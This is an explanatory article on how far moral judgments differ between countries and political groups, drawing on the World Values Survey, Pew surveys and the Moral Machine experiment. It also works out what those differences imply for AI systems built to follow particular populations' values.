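# How far moral judgments differ across cultures and political groups, and what that implies for AI systems that serve them

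## What moral disagreement is and how its size is expressed

Moral disagreement exists when people hold opposing convictions about what is right, wrong, permitted or required. Neighbours as well as nations disagree over issues such as abortion, euthanasia, capital punishment and eating meat. Researchers measure moral disagreement by asking the same questions of people in many countries, or of supporters of rival parties in one country, and comparing the answers. These comparisons now also matter to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because the systems give moral advice and take part in decisions that put one person's interests ahead of another's.

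A faithful AI system is one that sincerely serves the ethics of a particular population. The divergence rate between two such systems, each serving a different population, is the share of decisions in which they would choose differently. Developers often say that they want AI to act on human values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to particular countries, objects that this goal has no clear meaning until someone says whose values, and that success for one population counts as failure for the rest. How serious that failure is depends on the divergence rate. If two populations would want the same act in 99 decisions out of 100, the choice between them is a minor matter for most users, but it is a major one if they would agree in only 60.

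The question "whose values?" has several answers even within one country. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists a system's direct users, the people its decisions affect, the wider society and the policymakers who decide which values to promote. The question here concerns whole populations. A population holds many opinions, so a faithful system also needs a rule for choosing one action. The simplest rule is to follow the majority, and the examples below assume it.

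Philosophers disagree about what makes two moral convictions conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the case of Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, see two incompatible beliefs, at least one of which is false. Non-cognitivists, who deny that moral convictions are beliefs, see a clash of attitudes, such as desires that can't both be satisfied. On a crude form of subjectivism, Jane and Eric are each only reporting a personal attitude, and both reports can be true. On all three accounts, an AI system that shops for Jane would still avoid meat, while one that shops for Eric could buy it.

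### Four things that surveys measure

Studies of "moral values" ask people about at least four different things, and the results do not always move together.

The simplest kind of moral judgment is a *verdict on an act*. The World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in dozens of countries, asks how justifiable people find acts such as abortion, stealing or a man beating his wife. In a *choice in a dilemma*, the respondent must pick between two harmful options, such as whether a car with failed brakes should hit an old pedestrian or a young one. Someone who thinks both outcomes are terrible still has to choose, so their answer shows which one they think is worse but doesn't necessarily mean they approve of the other.

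Other questionnaires measure the *weight that people give to moral concerns*. Moral foundations theory lists concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, while the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges another set along dimensions such as openness to change versus conservation. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, treats these instruments as measures of what people value and distinguishes them from the large datasets of moral decisions. The distinction is sensible because two people can care equally about loyalty and still disagree over whether reporting a colleague's fraud betrays it. People can also reach the same judgment through different concerns. One group may condemn a bus driver who drinks on duty because he broke the rules, and another because he endangered the passengers.

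Finally, people have *beliefs about what others think or would do*, which can be wrong. Psychologists study such errors directly, as in *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018). In work on AI, predictions of behavior are easy to confuse with moral judgments, since a language model can predict what people would do without recommending it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) therefore looks separately at what a model rates as morally right, what it predicts humans would do and what it decides itself. A system that acted only on its predictions would reproduce how people are expected to behave, including their lapses, and that behavior could differ from what they think is right.

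Verdicts and dilemma choices are the most useful evidence for estimating a divergence rate, because they are closest to a decision. Weights help explain those decisions, and beliefs about others mostly serve as a warning. The literature on AI often groups all of these together as "morality". According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of that literature, researchers commonly measure morality through dilemma judgments, labels from moral foundations theory or ratings of acceptability. A large gap on one of these measures is weak evidence of a large gap on another.

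### Direction and degree

Two groups have a *difference of direction* when they favour opposite options. For example, most people in one group might think it wrong for a man to move his elderly mother into a care home when she can no longer live alone, while most people in the other think it fine. Two groups have a *difference of degree* when they favour the same option but one feels more strongly about it. For example, both might say that someone who finds a wallet with the owner's address inside should return it, but one group might hold that view more strongly.

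AI systems that faithfully reflected each group's judgments would give opposite advice about the care home and the same advice about the wallet. But a difference of degree can still matter when there is a reason not to act. If returning the wallet means losing a day's pay, the stricter group may say the finder must still return it, and the more relaxed group may say the finder doesn't have to. The groups then differ in direction on the trade-off, although they agreed about the simple case.

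The gap between two averages does not show which sort of difference lies behind it. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, suggest also reporting the absolute effect, which is the difference between the two groups' medians as a percentage of the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, medians of 1 and 3 give 100 × 2/9, or about 22%. They call two groups more different than similar only if the absolute effect exceeds 50% and the groups share less than half of their responses. Two medians more than half a scale apart must lie on opposite sides of its midpoint, so if the midpoint separates approval from disapproval, any pair that passes this test differs in direction. But many pairs that differ in direction fail it. Medians of 5 and 6, for example, lie on either side of the midpoint of 5.5, yet their absolute effect is only 11%. That figure fairly summarizes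 how alike the two groups are, but a system that must either do the thing or not do it would act differently depending on which group's median it followed.

### The standardized gap

Surveys use scales of different lengths, so researchers need a common unit. The usual one is the standard deviation within groups, which measures how far individuals typically fall from their own group's average. The *standardized gap*, or Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by that standard deviation. If one country averages 6 and another 5, and the standard deviation within each is 2, then *d* = 0.5.

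If both groups' scores are normally distributed (bell-shaped) with equal spread, *d* converts into two more intuitive quantities. *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) defines both. The first is the overlap of the two distributions, 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The second is the probability that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group, Φ(|d|/√2). For *d* = 0.5, the overlap is about 80% and the probability is about 64%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. So knowing someone's group tells you rather little about that person's answer, even though the groups differ on average.

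By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small gap, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a methods guide for psychologists, calls these values arbitrary and advises relating a gap to its practical consequences. For AI systems, the consequence depends heavily on where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If *d* is 0.5 and the line falls midway between the two groups' averages, about 60% of the higher group and 40% of the lower group call the act acceptable, so two systems that each follow one group's majority would reach opposite verdicts. If the line is instead one standard deviation above the lower group's average, the figures are about 31% and 16%, and both systems would refuse. With bell-shaped distributions, the majorities oppose each other only when the line falls between the two averages, so the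 same gap can produce opposing majorities on one issue and majorities that differ only in size on another.

Answers to moral questions often do not follow a bell curve. On theft or violence they tend to cluster at "never justifiable", and some populations are far more divided than others. Perugini and colleagues simulated data with these features and found that the overlap computed from *d* became biased when the groups had unequal spreads. In one of their set-ups, two groups have the same average, but the standard deviation in one is five times that in the other. Because *d* is zero, the formula gives an overlap of 100%, while calculating it directly from two normal curves with those spreads gives about 35%. A united country and a deeply divided one can therefore have the same average, so it helps to look at the whole distribution of answers when a study reports it.

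### Shares of variance and correlations

Studies of many countries more often report the *between-group share of variance*, also called the intraclass correlation (ICC), than a gap for every pair of countries. Naqvi (2026), in *Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing*, uses it for the proportion of the variation among individuals that occurs between countries. The rest is variation among people within the same country.

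Suppose the share is 15%. Set the total variance at 1, so that country averages have a variance of 0.15 and individuals within a country have a variance of 0.85. The difference between the averages of two randomly chosen countries has a variance of 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. Taking the square root, and dividing by the within-country standard deviation √0.85, gives the typical standardized gap:

√(2 × 0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.59

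"Typical" here means the root-mean-square gap, which weights wide gaps more heavily. If the country averages follow a bell curve, half of all pairs of countries are less than about 0.40 apart, and roughly one pair in twenty is more than about 1.16 apart.

The same 15% between-country share can give very different impressions. It means that 85% of moral variation is unrelated to nationality, and also that typical countries are more than half a standard deviation apart. The figure for individuals is perhaps the most helpful: two random people from different countries are only about 8% further apart, in root-mean-square terms, than two random people from the same country. People may still disagree strongly within every country, so a low between-country share doesn't prove consensus. If they do, the interesting divergence is between systems that serve rival domestic groups.

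Research on politics usually reports a correlation *r* between ideology, on a scale from left to right, and some moral score. To turn it into a gap one must first decide which people to compare. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *A Simple, Interpretable Conversion from Pearson's Correlation to Cohen's d*, base the conversion on a fixed contrast in the first variable. A natural contrast is between people one standard deviation to the left of centre and people one standard deviation to the right. They are two standard deviations apart in ideology, so their expected moral scores differ by 2*r* standard deviations. Among people of the same ideology the scores still scatter, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Dividing one by the other gives

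*d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.3, which sounds modest, becomes a gap of about 0.63.

The same formula works for two separate groups, such as the voters of two parties, only if the groups are equal in size. Metsämuuronen (2026) shows in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* that a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a gap of 0.52 between two equal groups, but to 1.18 if one group contains 95% of the people. The simple formula therefore badly understates the gap between a mainstream party and a fringe one.

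Each row of the table gives a standardized gap and the corresponding figures on the other measures, assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

| Standardized gap (*d*) | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher | Between-country share of variance with this typical gap | Correlation with ideology that gives this gap one standard deviation either side of centre |
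|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 11% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 24% | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 80% | 42% | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 32% | 92% | 67% | 0.71 |

### What "deep" can mean

Discussions of moral relativism often start from the claim that moral disagreement is deep and widespread, an empirical thesis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) associates with relativism. "Deep" can mean that a difference is large, that it lasts, or that it is rooted in basic values and would survive agreement on all the facts. A difference can be large and lasting without being rooted in basic values. Some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it, and they may have disagreed for centuries, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both verdicts could follow from the same basic principles if conditions in the societies differ. People likewise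 split over the death penalty partly because they hold different beliefs about its effects. The divergence rate at a given moment depends on how large the differences are and where they fall, regardless of their origin. How long the differences last determines how long an estimate of the rate stays valid, and their roots determine whether better information would bring two faithful systems closer together. Separating values from beliefs requires special tests, and philosophers have a stricter category, "radical" disagreement, which would persist even in the best circumstances for human inquiry that could be hoped for. Nobody knows how much of the world's moral disagreement is radical, in part because philosophers have not settled which influences on a moral judgment, such as emotion, count as distortions.

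## Which acts people call justifiable in the World Values Survey

The largest collection of moral judgments about acts comes from the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has run seven waves of interviews, from 1981 to the early 2020s. Its combined data cover about 450,000 people in 105 countries. In each wave, local teams interview a new sample of adults meant to represent the country's population, so researchers can track a country's opinion over the decades but not any one person's.

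One part of the questionnaire asks respondents to rate acts from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". The acts include abortion, divorce, euthanasia, cheating on taxes, taking a bribe and a man beating his wife. Researchers now put the same list to AI models. Analysts often convert a country's average to a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages below use that scale. The ratings can be ambiguous, since someone who picks 5 for divorce may think it is fine in some marriages and wrong in others, or may be unsure. A person can also find divorce sad, or rule it out for themselves, and still rate it as justifiable.

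The survey is best known for the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place countries according to their average answers. *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society*, a paper that uses the map, describes its two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress them less. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values, which favour gender equality, tolerance of foreigners, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

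A country's position on the map therefore depends on its people's moral judgments, religious belief, trust in others and worries about security. Two countries can be far apart because one is more devout, even if their people would judge most acts the same way.

### Acts that divide countries and acts that do not

Countries disagree widely about sex, marriage and the end of life. The most recent average for divorce is 0.74 in Australia and 0.15 in Pakistan. For homosexuality it is 0.74 in Canada and 0.44 in Hong Kong, although both are about equally rich. Countries disagree much less about theft, bribery and violence against other people, because answers in most countries cluster near "never justifiable". They still differ in how many people allow exceptions, but these are mostly differences of degree.

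Averages don't show how many people hold each view. Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) is a more convenient source for that. Between January and May 2025, Pew asked more than 30,000 adults whether nine behaviors were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table gives the range of answers and the number of countries in which more than half of adults called each behavior unacceptable.

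| Behavior | Lowest share calling it unacceptable | Highest share calling it unacceptable | Countries with a majority calling it unacceptable | Between-country share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53% (France) | 92% (Indonesia, Turkey) | 25 of 25 | 6% |
| Using marijuana | 19% (Canada) | 91% (Indonesia) | 14 of 25 | 17% |
| Viewing pornography | 20% (Japan) | 85% (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 11 of 24 | 12% |
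| Gambling | 27% (Canada) | 89% (Indonesia) | 10 of 25 | 14% |
| Having an abortion | 5% (Sweden) | 93% (Indonesia) | 9 of 25 | 26% |
| Homosexuality | 5% (Germany, Sweden) | 96% (Nigeria) | 6 of 25 | 33% |
| Drinking alcohol | 7% (Australia, Sweden) | 83% (Indonesia) | 5 of 25 | 20% |
| Getting a divorce | 4% (Sweden) | 65% (India) | 2 of 25 | 16% |
| Using contraceptives | 1% (Sweden) | 48% (India) | 0 of 25 | 15% |

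The last column is calculated from Pew's percentages, with every country counted equally and each answer treated as either "unacceptable" or not. On average across countries, 35% of respondents called homosexuality "unacceptable", so the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.228. The variance of the 25 country percentages around their average is about 0.075, which is 33% of the total.

The between-country share, like the standardized gap, doesn't show whether majorities in different countries disagree. The share is almost the same for gambling (14%) and contraception (15%), but a majority condemns gambling in ten countries and contraception in none. AI systems that followed national majorities would therefore differ across countries on gambling but not on contraception.

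Within a single pair of countries, too, the widest gap may not put the majorities on opposite sides. Sweden and the United States differ most on abortion, which 5% of Swedes and 47% of Americans call unacceptable, but neither figure is a majority. The gap on pornography is much smaller, but it does divide the majorities, since 36% of Swedes and a narrow majority of Americans, 52%, call it unacceptable. Marijuana also divides them, but there the Swedes are stricter, with 59% objecting compared with 23% of Americans.

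That last result is a reason not to rank whole countries from permissive to strict. Indonesia and Nigeria are near the top of almost every column, but many countries are strict about some things and relaxed about others. In South Korea, around four in five adults condemn gambling and marijuana, but only 12% condemn divorce. Americans are among the most relaxed about gambling, yet 90% condemn affairs, nearly as high a share as in Indonesia.

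Pew offers a third answer, "not a moral issue", that the World Values Survey lacks. Among Australians, 25% call gambling morally acceptable and another 43% say it is not a moral issue. On the World Values Survey, these two groups might give gambling the same high rating. An AI system that followed either group's view would help someone place a bet, but a remark on the ethics of gambling would be out of place for the larger group.

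The counts also depend on which countries Pew surveyed. Ten of the 25 are European, and the list excludes China, Pakistan and all Arab countries. So "six of 25" doesn't mean that a quarter of the world's countries, or of its people, condemn homosexuality.

Religion explains part of the pattern, but people of the same religion disagree sharply across countries. Pew found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians, the figure is 40% in Spain, 7% in Sweden, and a majority in Africa, Latin America and the United States. Even people with no religion partly share the views of those around them. In Brazil and South Africa, most of them object to abortion, compared with about one in ten or fewer in Europe. An AI system that inferred users' views on abortion from their religion, without accounting for their country, would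 often be wrong.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Pew asked about only nine behaviors, many of them involving sex or vice. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, calculating the between-country share for most of the World Values Survey's seventh wave. Its main results cover 243 questions and 87,882 people in 59 countries. A larger version of the data adds the European Values Study, a similar survey, and covers 147,260 people in 88 countries, but only 139 questions are available for all of those countries. The main results use the smaller version because the larger one contains so many Western countries.

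The team computed a share for each question and averaged the shares within each area of life. To check that the results didn't depend on how the questions were grouped, they sorted them in two ways. They first used the survey's own headings. They also asked 20 university-educated English speakers to assign the questions to seven domains, and kept only the questions on which at least 60% of these judges agreed. The table lists results for six of the seven domains. The typical gap is calculated with the conversion introduced earlier and is approximate because each share is itself an average.

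| Domain | Between-country share of variance | Typical standardized gap (*d*) between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 0.95 |
| Religion | 26% | 0.84 |
| Migration | 17% | 0.64 |
| Corruption | 17% | 0.64 |
| Economy | 13% | 0.55 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.44 |

The sexuality figure is close to the 33% calculated above from Pew's question on homosexuality, which is reassuring because the two projects used different questions and mostly different respondents. The corruption figure is easy to misread because Palikot and colleagues discuss it as a difference in how people perceive corruption. A Nigerian and a Dane can disagree about how many officials take bribes and still agree that none should.

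When questions are grouped under the survey's own headings, answers about religious values, social capital, stereotypes and having certain groups as neighbours vary a lot between countries. Answers about economic values, the qualities people want in children, science and membership of organizations vary much less, with average shares below 10%. The importance of family hardly varies. People everywhere care about their families but disagree about divorce, so people can share a priority and still judge a particular act differently.

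Palikot and colleagues call a between-country share of the variation high if it is above 15%, moderate from 10% to 15% and small from 5% to 10%, and they see very little effect of country below 3%. They acknowledge that other researchers use different cut-offs, as does their own second method, which divides the between-country correlation by the within-country correlation to get a ratio, *E*. Variation counts as mostly individual if *E* is below 0.58 and as mostly between countries if *E* is above 1.73. Because the squares of the two correlations add up to one, the between-country share equals *E*²/(1 + *E*²), and these cut-offs correspond to shares of 25% and 75%. A question with a share of 20% therefore counts as highly dependent on country by the first standard and as mainly individual by the second. No domain came near 75%, and even the most divisive one varied more within countries than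 between them.

The ranking of questions was nearly identical under the two methods (a correlation of 0.98), and it also held up when the researchers grouped people by town, region or seven broad cultural zones instead of by country. It was less stable when they changed the set of countries, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the 59-country and 88-country versions. So the finding that sexuality and religion divide people more than science does looks solid, but the exact shares depend on which countries are included.

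Earlier research with other questions reached a similar ranking. For *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) surveyed 8,883 people, nearly all of them students, in 33 countries with about two thirds of the world's population. They drew items from measures of nearly 50 psychological variables because they suspected that cross-cultural psychologists had been studying the differences they expected and missing bigger ones. The biggest differences concerned religion, everyday behavior governed by norms, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnic nationalism. Items on moral foundations differed moderately. General values, a popular subject in the field, were not among the topics that differed most.

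Saucier and colleagues chose students partly so that differences in education wouldn't be mistaken for differences in culture. That choice can bias the share of variation that lies between countries in either direction. Students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, which lowers the share. But students in the same country are alike in age and schooling, which reduces the variation within countries and raises the share. Palikot and colleagues put the share for religiosity in studies of this sort at up to about 40%, well above the 26% in their own representative samples, so the second effect may be stronger for religion. Differences in the questions could also explain the gap.

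Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much weight people give to broad values and found more consensus than disagreement between countries. They used three datasets, each measuring values differently: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They concluded that strong claims about culture determining values were wrong. The importance of being devout is at least one partial exception, with about 25% of the variation lying between countries, according to Palikot and colleagues.

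This result is compatible with the large gaps over homosexuality and abortion, because Fischer and Schwartz measured people's value priorities, while the gaps are in judgments of particular acts. Agreement on priorities still helps somewhat if a faithful AI system has to explain itself to people who disagree.

A low between-country share can also understate the influence of culture, because it doesn't capture what all cultures teach. If every society taught its children equally well that stealing is wrong, nationality would explain none of the remaining variation in attitudes to theft, although everyone had learned the rule from their culture. Careless answers also lower the share. When respondents misread a question or pick a number at random, their errors count as variation within the country, so a single question usually makes countries look more alike than they are. Countries can also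 differ in how they use rating scales, which has the opposite effect.

Some of the variation within countries follows education, sex and age. In Mexico, 70% of adults with less than a secondary education call marijuana use unacceptable, compared with 39% of those with more, a gap as wide as the one between Brazil and the Netherlands. Women in Spain and South Korea are 22 percentage points more likely than men to object to pornography, and in both countries most women object while most men do not. In Greece, 40% of men condemn homosexuality, compared with 20% of women. Older people tend to be stricter, although extramarital affairs are an exception. In Canada, 85% of adults under 40 condemn them, compared with 73% of older adults. On several of these questions, an AI system that followed the national majority would contradict the views of a large, identifiable part of the population.

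### One number for the distance between two cultures

Researchers who want a single figure for how much two populations differ across all their beliefs, values and behaviors usually use the cultural fixation index. It adapts a statistic from population genetics that compares how often each variant of a gene occurs in two populations. The cultural version treats each survey question as a gene and each possible answer as a variant.

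For a question with two answers, the index is calculated from two probabilities. The first is the chance that two random people from the same country disagree, averaged over the two countries. The second is the chance that two random people disagree in a pool made up equally of both countries. The index is one minus the ratio of the first to the second. If the same share of people answer yes in both countries, the two probabilities are equal and the index is 0. If everyone in one country answers yes and everyone in the other answers no, the first probability is 0 and the index is 1.

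In Pew's figures, 5% of people in Sweden and 96% in Nigeria call homosexuality unacceptable. Two people from the same country disagree about 9% of the time, and two people drawn from the two countries combined disagree about 50% of the time, so the index is about 0.83. For affairs, the figures are 77% and 83%, and the index is below 0.01. An average over hundreds of questions will usually be low, because most questions resemble the one on affairs more than the one on homosexuality.

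Published distances are low. *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?*, a review of who takes part in organizational research, notes that the index can in theory reach 1. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students in an American MBA programme, used distances from the United States based on answers from 170,247 people in 85 nations. The distances for the students' home countries ranged from 0.025 to 0.192. These differences are larger than the numbers may suggest. On a single bell-shaped measure, two groups of equal size with 19% of the variance between them are almost one standard deviation apart, and with 2.5% they are about 0.3 standard deviations apart.

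Unlike the Inglehart–Welzel map, the index uses the whole distribution of answers, so it can distinguish a divided country from a united one with the same average. But it shares the map's weakness for estimating how often two AI systems would decide differently. It gives a question about trust in newspapers as much weight as one about abortion, and it doesn't show whether the majorities in two countries are on opposite sides.

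In *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, White and Muthukrishna (2026) applied the index to groups within countries. WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. They took World Values Survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022, divided each country's respondents by education, and measured each group's cultural distance from the United States and other countries. More educated people were closer to the Anglosphere and Western Europe. They were not reliably closer to China, Russia or India, so education doesn't make people more cosmopolitan in general. Income and self-reported social status did not show the same pattern.

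LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that educated people were significantly closer to the United States in their values in 70% of the countries. Russians with little schooling were very distant from Americans, while those with a degree were much closer. White warned against concluding that graduates everywhere think alike, because their values still vary considerably. The data can't establish that schooling changes people's values, since those who reach university may come from more Western-minded families.

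Anyone who tests an AI system by recruiting university students or online workers in several countries will therefore probably understate how far the populations differ. The results may still describe the system's present users fairly well, if they too are more educated than their compatriots.

### Whether countries are growing apart

Countries' average answers to value questions in the World Values Survey have grown further apart since 1981, according to an analysis that Talhelm (2026) discusses in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* The analysis covers the 40 value questions included in all seven waves and the 76 countries that took part at least twice. For each question and wave, the analysts calculated the standard deviation of the countries' average answers. Over the four decades, this spread grew by 28% across the 40 questions, and it tended to rise for 27 of them.

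The spread between countries grew much more on some questions than on others. Countries moved apart most on whether six acts are justifiable (homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion) and on the importance of teaching children obedience. The spread rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. In general, countries diverged more on questions that were more closely tied to emancipative values, an index that may not be comparable across countries. Questions that separate religious from secular outlooks showed no such tendency.

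Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Both countries became more accepting of divorce, but Australia did so much faster. Its average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistan's rose from 0.10 to 0.15, widening an already considerable gap.

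Countries often diverge because some change faster than others. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average justifiability rating for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. On the seven most divisive questions, North and South America, Europe and Oceania moved steadily towards emancipative values, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same.

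Some of the widening may come from the scale itself. When nearly everyone in every country rejects an act, country averages can hardly differ. The spread has to grow once a few countries begin to accept the act, and it would shrink again if the rest followed. The 141% figure for homosexuality could therefore reflect either a lasting split or a period in which some countries moved early and others will move later. The averages to date are equally consistent with both.

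The set of countries also changed between waves, so part of the trend might have come from countries that joined later and had unusual values. The analysts checked this by repeating the calculation for countries with long records, and the divergence remained. One check used 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the global middle in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven most divisive questions, divergence grew mostly up to the fifth wave, in the second half of the 2000s, and then levelled off. The evidence that values are diverging is therefore stronger for the period up to about 2010 than for the years since.

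Pew Research Center's figures since 2013 fit this later, more mixed picture. In half of the 22 countries it surveyed in both 2013 and 2025, people have become less likely to condemn divorce. The share who condemn it fell most in Kenya, from 59% to 30%, which brought Kenyans closer to Europeans. In India, the share rose from 53% to 65%.

Although values diverged across the world as a whole, neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similarity of values more than doubled between the first wave and the seventh, from 0.16 to 0.35. Talhelm mentions a similar pattern in Europe, where the values of European Union members converged between 1992 and 2011 but moved away from those of countries outside it. An AI system for a region such as Scandinavia or East Asia may therefore have become easier to justify, and a single global system harder.

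Talhelm's explanation is that modernization sometimes widens small differences between societies, because wealth and technology give people more freedom to act on the values they already have. The older theory holds that modernization affects every society in the same way. He uses China as a test because its provinces share a government and all grew enormously between 1982 and 2020. Growing rice in paddies requires neighbours to coordinate irrigation and share labour, and rice-growing provinces are more collectivist today than wheat-growing ones. Over those years, the correlation between rice farming and a census index of collectivism, built from measures such as divorce and living alone, rose from 0.18 to 0.38, even though the rice provinces grew slightly faster than the wheat provinces.

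The evidence for the seed model is thin so far. Two correlations based on about 30 provinces can differ by this much without any deep change. The census index also records living arrangements, and Talhelm expects behaviors that depend on money, such as living alone, to converge as countries get richer, so his main test uses the kind of evidence he thinks the model is least suited to explain. One of his survey examples also shows convergence. The share of people who want children to learn responsibility rose from about 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Answers to the 40 questions did diverge, but the reason is still a guess.

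That divergence is compatible with White and Muthukrishna's finding that more educated people hold more Western values. Schooling has expanded in most of the world, but countries need not have converged, because Western countries' values were changing too. A graduate in Ankara may be closer to today's Americans than her less educated neighbour is, while Turkey as a whole is further from today's Americans than it was from those of 1990. Both analyses use the same survey, but White and Muthukrishna compare people within a country at roughly one time, while the 40-question analysis compares countries over four decades.

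The findings on income are harder to reconcile. Rich countries have values similar to those of other rich countries, but White and Muthukrishna found that within countries, educated people were closer to the West in their values and richer people were not. Perhaps growing up in a rich society, with its schools and pensions, matters more than having money oneself. The link between national wealth and distinctive values is also mainly European. In the 40-question analysis, richer countries in Asia and Africa were not reliably further from the global middle, so economic growth there is a weak basis for predicting that their moral judgments will come to match those of Sweden or Canada.

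## Choices between lives in the Moral Machine and trolley studies

The largest collection of choices in moral dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched in June 2016 to find out what the public expects of a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Their paper *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models.

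### How the experiment turns choices into numbers

Visitors to the Moral Machine site see a car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

A Moral Machine session consists of 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 include two for each of six factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. In each of these 12, the site also randomizes who dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The nine factors combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a player is very unlikely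 to see the same one twice.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how much one attribute changes the chance of being spared. For age, it is the share of times that players spared the young group minus the share of times that they spared the old one. Other features may favour one side in a particular dilemma, for example if the old people are crossing against the lights. But the site assigns these features at random, so over many dilemmas they favour the young about as often as the old, and the remaining difference is due to age.

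Players have to spare exactly one side. If they spare the young with probability *p*, they spare the old with probability 1 − *p*, and so

AMCE = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which gives *p* = (1 + AMCE)/2

The worldwide AMCE for age is 0.49, so players spared the young in about 74.5% of these decisions. An AMCE of 0 would mean they spared young and old equally often, and 1 would mean they always spared the young.

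The other two preferences of similar strength were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Players also tended to spare people of higher status and people crossing legally. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and pedestrians, and for letting the car stay on course. The characters they were most likely to save were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they saved criminals less often than dogs. These worldwide figures pool everyone's decisions, so they mostly reflect the countries with the most players.

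### Whether majorities in different countries disagree

If the AMCE for sparing the young is 0.40 in one country and 0.60 in another, 70% of decisions in the first country and 80% in the second spare the young. The majority makes the same choice in both countries even though the second AMCE is 50% larger, so two AI systems that followed the two majorities would never disagree about a case in which only age differed. Nationality is also a weak predictor of an individual's choice here. If each person always chose the same way, two random people from different countries would disagree 38% of the time, compared with an average of 37% for two people from the same country.

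Countries appear to differ in the strength of four preferences but not in their direction. When Awad and colleagues plotted the preference for sparing the young in 87 countries, their scale ran from 0.4 to 0.6, as did their scale for sparing more people. The scale for sparing people of higher status ran from 0.2 to 0.5, which corresponds to sparing them in 60% to 75% of decisions. The scale for sparing people who cross legally also stayed above zero.

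The researchers report exceptions only for gender. Players in "nearly all countries" preferred to spare women, and the scale for this preference runs from 0 to 0.3, so in the few remaining countries the choice was probably close to an even split. Some countries could also plausibly reverse the preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Both preferences are weak worldwide, so a country wouldn't have to be very unusual to have the opposite one.

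Countries whose majorities agree in a simple case may disagree when factors conflict. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 80% in another would save a child over one elderly person. If the choice were instead between the child and three elderly people, and both figures fell by 25 points, 45% in the first country and 55% in the second would save the child.

Some of the differences between countries may cancel out when the choice is between one child and several elderly people. Players in individualistic countries put more weight on numbers than players in collectivistic ones, which favors the elderly group, but they also put more weight on youth, which favors the child. Players in both kinds of country prefer to save the young and to save more people, so Awad and colleagues seem too pessimistic about most cases when they warn that the split between individualistic and collectivistic cultures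 could be an important obstacle to universal machine ethics.

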